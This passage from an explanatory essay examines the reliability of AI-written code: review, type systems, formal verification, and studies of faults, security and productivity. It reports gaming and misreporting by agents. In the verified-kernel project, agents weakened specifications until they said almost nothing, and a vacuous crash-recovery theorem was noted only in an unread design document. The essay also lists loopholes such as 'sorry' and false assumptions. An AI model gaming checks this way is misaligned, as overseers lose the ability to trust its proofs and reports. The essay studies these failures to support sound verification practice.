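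Varying the instructions adds even less independence. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt barely affected which tests a program failed, even when they asked for an unconventional solution. But instructions can make a reviewer more thorough. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a comprehensive list of findings raised its recall by about 5 percentage points at similar cost, more than combining three reviews did on average. Opus 5 barely improved, perhaps because it already reported more findings by default.

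Misleading text in the change itself can still cause correlated errors after a team changes the model or the instructions. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both explained what the code was meant to do. The code did something else, and every model approved it. A team could withhold the description until the reviewer has worked out what the code does, though the reviewer would then have less information for spotting a misunderstood request.

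Running the code gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the author's account. In another task, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed program, and found that the program got the required identifiers from only two of the nine pages tested. Other models missed the bug. Any model could find the July fault the same way if it tested a summer date.

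## When can a proof or a compiler check replace review?

Some checks examine the code itself and rule out a kind of fault in every possible run, so they don't depend on someone choosing an input that triggers the fault. Such a check can replace a reviewer for the faults it covers, but most cover far less than a reviewer looks for.

### From type checking to proof

Type checking is the weakest of these guarantees and the most common. It sorts values into types, such as numbers, text and dates, and rejects code that mixes them up. How much it catches depends on how precise the types are. Suppose the booking website has one type for "a reminder" and another for "a reminder or nothing". The checker will reject the code that crashed when somebody cancelled an old booking, because that code deletes a reminder without making sure one exists. With separate types for UTC and London times, the checker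 would reject the July fault too. But somebody has to define those types, and an agent could still get past the check by relabelling a UTC time as a London time without changing the hour.

Memory-safety rules govern how a program uses memory. A program in C can write past the end of a list or keep using memory it has already released, and attackers often exploit such faults. The compiler for Rust, the language Bun has moved to, tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use it after the owner has released it. Rust programs also check list positions as they run, and stop rather than read outside the list. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in sections marked "unsafe", which reviewers still need to read. Memory safety also doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as sending a reminder at the wrong hour.

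Static analysis tools examine code without running it and look for a wider range of faults than Rust's compiler does. For example, a tool might trace where each value can go and warn that customers' email addresses reach a log file. No tool can answer such questions correctly for every program, so each one misses some faults or raises some false alarms, and most do both. A clean result is therefore usually weaker evidence than a pass from Rust's compiler. A few tools never miss the kinds of fault they check for, but they raise more false alarms.

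Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee. Somebody writes the specification in mathematical form, and a program checks a proof that the code meets it for every input. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq rely on a small program called a kernel to check every step of the proof, as Yao explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). With Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, an extension of Rust, the programmer instead adds hints to the code, and an automatic solver tries to work out the rest of the proof.

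The checker examines only the finished text, so it doesn't matter who wrote the code or the proof. If a model writes both and makes the same mistake in each, the checker still rejects the proof because it contains a false step. Readers have to trust the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks proofs, instead of the author. The kernel is small enough for other people to rewrite as a cross-check. The project behind the Lean proof assistant lists independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, alongside its own in C++ (Lean, 2026).

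Teams have to close loopholes that let code pass the checker without a valid proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny a programmer can tell the verifier to assume something false, which lets it prove anything. Teams can ban these constructs automatically. They also have to stop the agent from changing the specification.

### The specification of a sorting function

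This Dafny function is supposed to sort a list of whole numbers:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line is the specification. It requires the output, "b", to be in order, with no number larger than any number after it. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the function meets the specification and Dafny accepts it.

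The specification also has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A specification for a sorting function should require the output to be in order and to contain the same multiset of values as the input, meaning the same values, each occurring the same number of times. If it required only that the output be in order and as long as the input, three zeros would be a correct answer for 5, 3, 7. If it required only that the output be in order and contain the same set of values, the function could drop duplicates.

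With both lines in the specification, the function has to sort the list. One simple method takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in the output. To prove this correct, the author supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that after *k* numbers, the output is in order and contains exactly the first *k* numbers of the input. The verifier checks that this is true at the start, when *k* is 0 and the output is empty, and that each insertion keeps it true. When *k* reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies both lines of the specification.

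After that, nobody needs to review the loop, but somebody does need to review the two "ensures" lines, because a proof of the wrong specification is still a valid proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models prove too little. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny. On a set of short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" line at all. For those, Dafny had checked little more than that they would finish without certain errors. This was partly due to the method's prompt, whose example had no "ensures" line either.

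The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11–15% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though some of the tests could be wrong.

### How often models write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could write code from formal specifications and prove that the code met them. Most tasks involved a single function, and solutions were typically under 100 lines. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages between them. A solution counted if the proof checker accepted it and a separate script found no loopholes.

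| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The figures in the last column are the ones often quoted, but no single model achieved them. *AlgoVeri* (2026), which set the same problems in all three languages, also found Dafny the easiest, because its solver automates more of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. About a quarter of the successes therefore proved something other than what the task's author intended.

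Results improved quickly. Yao reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark when it could search Lean's mathematical library and make up to 50 model calls per task. Newer models tested under the old rules, without extended reasoning, did about as well as their predecessors, so the tools and the extra model calls probably explain much of the gain. On *VERINA*, another set of Lean tasks, OpenAI's o3 completed only 4.9% of the proofs with one attempt per task. *WybeCoder* (2026) reached 74.1% on a version of these tasks using Claude 4.5 Opus, with up to 16 agents per problem. It also verified Heapsort, a faster and more intricate algorithm than insertion sort.

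Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, tested their system on DafnyBench, which supplies the code and the specification, so the system only has to add the missing hints. It completed 92.7% of the 782 tasks, which they present as 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result. The true lead is smaller, because Bursuc and colleagues had already reached 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. On 250 competition problems, where the system also had to write the code, it succeeded on 56.4% overall and 28% of the hard ones.

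Models do much worse when they also have to write the specification. The system built by Vempaty and colleagues, which starts from a description in ordinary language, succeeded in 7.79% of 6,870 attempts at one set of Rust problems.

Whole codebases are even harder to verify. In *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications when it wrote both code and proofs. But in 116 of 172 pairings of a codebase with an agent, the agent never produced a complete solution, either when it wrote both code and proofs or when it wrote only the proofs. A high success rate on individual specifications can still mean few complete solutions. For example, an agent with an independent 87.3% chance of meeting each of a codebase's 20 specifications would meet all of them only about 7% of the time.

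*SeVerus* (2026) removed parts of existing proofs and asked agents to rebuild them. Two of the three agents rebuilt the entire proof on small Rust projects. On NRKernel, a larger project, they proved only 47 and 42 of 153 lemmas, the intermediate results that a long proof depends on.

### A verified operating system

With expert direction, agents have gone well beyond these benchmarks. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly.

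The main theorem concerns what a user sees on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The theorem covers every way the processor's cores could interleave their work, and power failures at any moment. It applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, and took 102 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that it took 2,153 agent hours and cost under $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus cloud machines. These figures leave out their own time, which was considerable. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of the paper, and they had to supply most of the abstractions themselves. Agents without a precise goal sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting any closer to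 a proof.

For comparison, Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that verifying seL4, an earlier kernel with 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. The two proofs establish different things, and the later team could use tools that had improved for years. Even so, the reduction in effort looks real and very large.

The work also found 13 bugs, ten of them in the kernel. In one, a request to kill process 0 marked an unused slot as killed, so the next program to occupy that slot died as soon as it started. Agents also made the proof easier to maintain, because after each change to the kernel, an agent repaired the affected proofs within several hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want that job.

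### Will proof become routine?

Kleppmann thinks a proof can replace review. In his newsletter *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, he argues that reviewing AI-written code by hand wastes much of the time saved by generating it. He expects models to make proofs far less work to write, and proof checkers to reject invalid proofs, however plausible they look. De Moura (2026) makes a similar case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* and points out that nobody has proved Claude's C compiler correct. He created the Lean proof assistant, so he has an interest in its adoption.

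In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read the 1.6 million lines. They could also be less careful with the specifications of individual functions, because conflicting specifications would have made the main theorem fail. But they did have to get the theorem itself and the assumptions it rests on right.

Those assumptions are one source of trouble. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data always returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes how a Claude agent then attacked the result with fuzzers. In about 106 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that every Lean program needs to run, and a crash in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. The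 xv6 proof also relies on a mathematical model of the processor, and one of the 13 bugs was in that model.

A proof that a program's output is correct also usually doesn't cover its speed. A function that tries every rearrangement of a list until it finds one in order meets the full sorting specification, but with 20 numbers it might need 2.4 quintillion tries. Breen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their system solved 127 easy and medium competition problems with a proof, but only 38 of those solutions passed the original tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Some of the delay came from the way Dafny translates programs into Python, so the same methods might run acceptably in a faster language.

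People leave requirements other than speed unstated too. A kernel that never produced any output would satisfy the xv6 theorem, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled this out by running the system. Their theorem also does not rule out one program reading another's data. Ordinary business software has many more such requirements, and few are as easy to state as "the output is a rearrangement of the input".

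Having models write the specifications is the obvious way to save that effort, but also the riskiest. Early in the xv6 project, agents would change a function's specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until the specification required almost nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced this by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files. But near the end of the project, they learned that their crash-recovery theorem was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither of them had read in full.

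Proof can therefore replace most reading of the code when a short statement captures what users need and someone who understands the problem checks that statement. For sorting and compression, a short statement comes close to capturing this. The email reminder is harder to specify than it looks. A model that overlooks time zones could write the specification "send the email one hour before the stored start time", and a busy reviewer would probably approve it. The agent's faulty code meets that specification, so the proof would succeed and the July reminders would still arrive two hours early.

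## Is AI-written code worse once it is in use?

Tests, reviews and proofs are used to predict how code will behave. Its record after merging is more direct evidence, because that is when users run into its faults and other programmers have to change it. Studies of merged code disagree, partly because it is hard to tell which code a model wrote and partly because they count different things.

### Identifying AI-written code

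Most studies look for traces that coding agents leave in a repository's history. An agent may open pull requests from its own account or name itself as co-author in the commit message. AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub, relies on such traces. They are fairly reliable when they appear. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev credits to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them.

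These signs miss any AI use that leaves no trace, such as code pasted from a chat window. Some of the code these studies count as human is therefore AI-written, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 pull requests labeled human in AIDev and estimated that 5.5% showed evidence of AI use and another 21% came from simple bots, mostly ones that update outside libraries. The true share of AI use is probably higher, because this check can't find pasted code either.

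Detectors label code as AI-written based on its style. They can find AI-written code that left no other trace, but they also mislabel some human code, and AI-written code is harder to detect after a person edits it. Other researchers avoid labelling code and compare projects before and after they adopt an AI tool. An adoption date shows when somebody started using the tool, but not how much they used it or whether they soon stopped.

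### Faults per change, per line and in total

Suppose a team starts using agents, and its monthly figures change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 100 | 200 |
| Lines per change | 50 | 100 |
| Faults found later | 5 | 16 |
| Faults per 100 changes | 5 | 8 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The code has 60% more faults per change but 20% fewer per line, and the team has more than three times as many faults to deal with in total. Faults per line is the fairest measure of how reliably a model writes code, unless the model adds unnecessary lines. Total faults matter more to customers and to whoever is on call.

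How a study weights code can change its result. Rahman and colleagues measured how soon other commits changed the lines written by Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks. Devin's lines changed at 0.90 times the rate of human-written lines when every line counted equally, but at 1.19 times the rate when every pull request counted equally. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and hardly any of those lines changed, so it greatly lowered the first figure but barely affected the second.

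### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence on whole projects. It compares 806 GitHub projects that added a settings file for Cursor, a coding tool, between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor. The researchers chose comparison projects with the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months.

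The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if warnings rose by 40% in the projects that adopted Cursor and by 10% in the others over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor would be roughly the difference. This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but the groups did follow similar trends before adoption.

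| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

Complexity here is a score from the analysis tool SonarQube that estimates how hard the code is to understand. The extra output came mostly in the first two months, but the extra warnings and complexity persisted.

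A second analysis tracked how these measures and the size of the codebase changed together. In this analysis, growth in code accounted for most of the growth in warnings. With size taken into account, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%, so the code was probably somewhat more convoluted than it needed to be.

He and colleagues also found that warnings and complexity slow a project down later. But complexity would have had to increase roughly threefold to cancel the early gains, far more than it did. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects continued to produce more code in months when people were still editing Cursor's settings file.

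Projects in this study were typically small, with a median of three contributors, and many of the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. A warning is also not necessarily a fault. The study's age is a bigger limitation, because the newest adopters started in March 2025, when agents were much weaker and most people still supervised Cursor closely.

### Code that other developers had to extend

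If AI-written code is harder to understand, other programmers should take longer to change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended one of the resulting programs, assigned at random, without AI.

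The second group took about as long whether or not the earlier author had used AI. Their code was also of similar quality, as measured by test coverage and by CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to follow. Their CodeHealth scores were slightly higher when they worked on code by people who regularly used AI, but that estimate was very uncertain.

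Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates CodeHealth, and several of his co-authors work for a software consultancy, so they have some commercial interest in the subject. However, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and a finding of no difference does not obviously help either company's sales. A more serious concern is that only the second phase was randomised. If the people who used AI in the first phase were better programmers, their skill could have hidden a harmful effect of the assistant.

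This result doesn't contradict the Cursor study. Each participant built one feature of fixed size, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a project accumulates extra code for months. Borg and colleagues name code bloat as a risk for future research to examine. They ran the experiment in late 2024, with assistants that suggested code while the developer wrote the program. The result suggests that a competent person using AI for a contained task leaves code that others can work with, but this might not hold when an agent writes the whole change.

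### Fixes after a pull request merges

Three studies from 2026 follow agents' code after merging and compare it with people's code in the same repositories. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used AIDev to look for later pull requests that repaired a mistake in an earlier one. They found that 22.9% of merged agent pull requests were followed within 30 days by a bug-fix pull request that edited one of the same files, but most of those fixes concerned something else. A language model then judged whether each fix repaired the original change, and by its judgment only 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had such a fix. One of the researchers checked a sample of the fixes the model had accepted and found that it was right about 90% of them, for agents and people alike.

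In the period covering both groups, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The relative gap is large, but it amounts to about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests.

Some of those extra fixes may reflect how people work with agents. In 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests, the agent that wrote the original code also wrote the fix, and opening another pull request takes little effort when an agent does the work. Rahman and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which Devin had changed its own earlier code, and in 14 of them it was continuing the original task or a series of similar tasks. A person might have finished everything before opening the first pull request. The method also misses fixes that programmers commit without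 a pull request.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines of code instead of pull requests. They followed 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and recorded when and why later commits changed or deleted each new line. Overall, later commits changed agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate of people's, which is not a significant difference. But commits that corrected something changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate of people's (95% interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

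The rate at which agents' lines changed relative to people's, counting all changes and not only corrections, varied a great deal between projects. This ratio was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. This is only a correlation, and careless projects may both skip review and give agents vaguer instructions, but it is what one would expect if human reviewers catch some of the agents' mistakes. In projects where agents had written more of the code, corrections, including those made by people, also made up a larger share of the following month's commits.

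Rahman and colleagues investigated why studies like these disagree. They analyzed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories in AIDev under 88 combinations of defensible choices, such as how to follow a line when it moves and whether to count lines or pull requests. Half the analyses covered Devin, and half covered agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. Code from the more closely supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and changed sooner in only one. Devin's code did not differ significantly from human code in 40 of 44.

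Code that survives longer isn't necessarily better. Programmers may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses that feature, or because they don't want to touch code they don't understand. They also rewrite good lines to add features. Corrections are a better measure of quality, but researchers have to work out from the commit message, and sometimes the code, whether a change corrected anything.

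The method used to classify commits can reverse the result. When Rahman and colleagues classified commits mainly by keywords, agents' lines had 0.68 times the correction rate of people's lines. When they used language models instead, the rate was 1.37 times that of people's lines. Neither result was significant. The keyword rules counted a commit as a bug fix if its message began with "fix:", even if it only tidied the code's layout. The language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, so 1.37 is the more believable figure. It is also close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, which came from a classifier that agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's labels on 100 commits.

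Another of the study's results seems to conflict with this. After correcting for the classifiers' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four commits that changed existing code fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written that code. But the estimate counts each commit once, however many lines it repairs, so fixes to agents' code could make up the same share of commits and still affect more of its lines.

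One commit often changes hundreds of lines in the same repository, so those lines are not statistically independent. Treating them as independent makes the margins of error about 50 times too narrow, according to Rahman and colleagues. In comparisons across different repositories, this mistake made Devin's code appear to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. With the correct margins, it appeared to do so in only 3.

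The choice of measure also explains why studies seem to disagree about who repairs agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code usually repairs it. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. The two findings can both be right because most of those commits were not bug fixes, and many came months later.

Overall, agents' code from 2025 and early 2026 probably needed about one and a half times as many fixes as people's. The evidence is not strong, because both significant results have intervals that start just above 1, and people may give agents different kinds of tasks. Reverts would be a clearer sign of trouble, but they are too rare to show whether agents' code is worse. The interval for Xia and Miller's revert estimate runs from about half to three and a half times the human rate. At the company that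 doubled its pull requests, the share that were reverts fell slightly.

A much larger study includes no human code, so it can't be used to compare AI-written code with human-written code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits. Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Almost nine in ten problems were matters of style or design that make code harder to maintain, and 22.7% of all problems were still there in the latest version. In one serious case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, but never defined the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. The fault stayed in the repository for over three weeks.

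### Security

Insecure code often works perfectly for ordinary users. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, Copilot wrote code that ran an operating system command through a shell, a program that interprets text as instructions. The command worked, but if part of its text came from a user, an attacker could add their own instructions. A later commit, written with Copilot's help, removed the risk.

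Ordinary tests won't detect such a fault, so security benchmarks have to check both whether the program does its job and whether it resists attack. A model's score should count only programs that pass both checks, because a program that does nothing would usually pass the security check. Liu and colleagues cite an early and widely quoted result that about 40% of AI-generated programs for security-sensitive tasks contained serious vulnerabilities. That study tested models that are now several generations old, and it did not measure how often people make the same mistakes. Experiments with human developers, reviewed by He and colleagues, gave mixed results on whether developers write more or less secure code with AI.

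Xia and Miller provide newer figures from real projects. They scanned every commit with Semgrep, which looks for insecure patterns in source code, and OSV-Scanner, which looks for outside libraries with known vulnerabilities.

| Findings per line, agents compared with people | All findings | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure patterns in source code | 1.14 times | 1.51 times |
| Vulnerable outside libraries | 1.10 times | 1.15 times |

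All four differences are statistically significant. The gap for serious problems in source code is the most worrying, though Semgrep flags suspicious patterns that may not be exploitable. Xia and Miller also measured how often later commits fixed security problems in the code. Lines written by agents received these fixes at 1.20 times the rate of lines written by people, but the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.75, so there may be no difference. Projects may also not have found some of the problems yet.

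Published vulnerabilities are harder to interpret than scanner findings. Researchers can trace one to an AI tool only if the commit that introduced it is labelled, so their counts leave out unlabelled AI code. To compare agents with people, they would need to know how much code each group had written and how long it had been in use. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how thoroughly code is searched. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. Many of these could have been in human-written code for years. A sharp rise in published vulnerabilities while models search this thoroughly wouldn't by itself show that new code has become less safe.

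### Incidents reported by vendors

Companies that sell tools for managing software report much larger problems. New Relic, which sells software that monitors programs as they run, surveyed leaders at US technology companies. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, these leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's code at review. In use, however, AI-written code caused close to twice as many critical problems as "peer-reviewed human-authored code". A large majority of organisations had at least one production failure linked to AI-written code in the past six months, and about three in ten had found new security vulnerabilities.

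The comparison is unfair to the AI tools because the human code had been through peer review, while most of the teams said they often released AI-written code without checking it line by line. The missing review could explain some or all of the difference. Help Net Security doesn't report how many people were surveyed, what counted as a critical problem, or whether the twofold figure comes from monitoring records or the leaders' estimates. The survey also found almost unanimous support for runtime monitoring, which New Relic sells. Still, tidy code could plausibly pass review and then fail under real conditions, which would fit reviewers' reports that polish makes them less suspicious.

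The most alarming figure comes from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. According to Bristowe's *Code review is theater now*, the company's analysis of more than 10,000 developers found that incidents per pull request had risen by 242.7%. Bristowe uses the figure to argue for automated checks during deployment, which is the business of his employer, Octopus Deploy.

He also says that developers merge 98% more pull requests and that bugs per developer have risen by 54%. If all these figures described the same developers, bugs per pull request would have fallen by about 22%, while incidents per pull request more than tripled and total incidents rose almost sevenfold. It seems more likely that the figures come from different samples or use different definitions than that bugs have become much more serious. An "incident" could be an outage that affects every customer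 or an automatic alert that someone closes after a minute. Without knowing how incidents were defined, we have reason to investigate the 242.7% increase but can't use it to estimate how much worse AI-written code is.

Even a well-defined rise in incidents would not show that AI wrote the faulty code. Companies that adopt AI tools often release software more frequently, hire differently and take on more projects, and any of these can cause incidents. Unlike the Cursor study, the vendors' figures include no comparison with similar organisations that did not adopt the tool.

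### Has the gap closed?

Anthropic describes its own code more favourably. Its essay defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Anthropic considers the first part settled, because staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than before. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged success from session records, so these figures count work that seemed finished at the time, even if faults appeared weeks later.

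Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was still worse than people's in late 2025 and had become about equal by mid-2026. The company expects it to be better within a year. The essay acknowledges that staff do not fully agree, but a highlighted summary in it omits that caveat. The essay also does not say how many people held this view or how their opinions were collected. These engineers know the code well and can compare it with a high human standard, but they work for the company that sells Claude and may now read much less of the code than they once did.

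Even if the staff are right, Anthropic's code could have more faults than before. The company's typical engineer merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If each line is as likely to contain a fault as it was then, each engineer adds about eight times as many faults a day, unless tests and reviews catch a larger share of them.

The age of the models may explain the conflict between Anthropic's view and the less favourable studies, but none of these studies tests this by comparing older and newer models on the same kind of work. The Cursor projects and the AIDev pull requests date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models that Anthropic's staff were judging. According to Bristowe, Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said that AI-written contributions to curl had gone from "slop" to genuinely good. Xia and Miller's data run to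 May 2026 and still show more corrections to agents' code, but their estimate combines a year of work by several agents, so a gap that closed in the last few months would barely affect it.

Differences in task and setting probably also matter. Anthropic's engineers know their codebase, understand Claude's weaknesses and have an automated reviewer check every change. Open-source projects receive agents' code from people with very different levels of skill and care, and some projects merge it without review. The same model could easily produce code as good as people's in one setting and worse in the other.

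Anthropic could test its staff's impression with its own records. It already tracks which merged lines Claude wrote, and it has traced past incidents on claude.ai to the bugs that caused them. A monthly comparison of how often Claude's lines and people's lines needed fixing would show whether the gap has closed, but the essay doesn't include one.

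## How much more working software do AI coding tools produce?

Extra faults may be acceptable if AI tools also greatly increase the amount of useful software that users get. Claims about "more software" can refer to lines written, changes merged, software released or value to users, and each of these can rise without the next. On the room-booking website, an agent might write 400 lines for the email reminder where a programmer would have written 150, but the team would still merge one change. If the agent split its work into three pull requests, the team would merge three changes but gain no extra features. Customers get the reminder only when the company releases a new version, and it has value only if more people then turn up to their meetings.

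### Trials that time the same work

A randomised trial can avoid the problem of counting output by measuring how long a task takes with and without AI. The best-known trial tested tools from early 2025, so its main result is out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

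Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Their mistaken belief matters more today than the slowdown, because many current productivity figures are people's estimates of their own speed.

An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). METR's developers may have had less to gain from AI because they knew their own projects very well, but the tools and tasks also differed.

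METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they used AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on completion time in either group.

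METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If she withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show no saving.

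Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. One person finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right. The developers' reluctance doesn't settle the question either, because the first trial's participants also thought AI was helping. People may also prefer a tool that makes work easier without making it faster.

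The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR published a survey in May instead. Surveys are easier to run, but they rely on self-estimates, which the first trial had shown to be unreliable. METR has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers could then no longer withhold particular tasks from the study, but even more of the most enthusiastic AI users might refuse to join.

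### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) instead used observational data, following more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used GitHub Copilot. This let them study autocomplete (which suggests code as a person types), agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

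The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They avoided current non-adopters because some might have been using AI privately. They compared how each pair's output changed over the following 30 weeks. The table shows the average effect in the last ten of those weeks.

| Change in weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
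|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The widely reported figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases come from adding across the rows. No single group of developers recorded those increases, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. A "project" is any repository a developer worked on in a given week, so 50% more projects doesn't mean 50% more finished products.

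The percentages also give every developer equal weight, and the least active ones gained the most. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another from 20 to 32, their average gain is 130%, but together they make only 67% more commits. For the busiest quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%.

People may adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would make it look more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no clear lasting effect, but developers made 23% more commits after adopting Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the 109% increase with supervised agents.

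The releases figure is less certain because it covers only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. Among the supervised agents, Claude Code had an effect of 29%, while Copilot's agent and OpenAI's Codex had effects of about 1% and 0%. The people who chose Claude Code may have been more skilled, so the difference doesn't show that Claude Code is better at getting software released.

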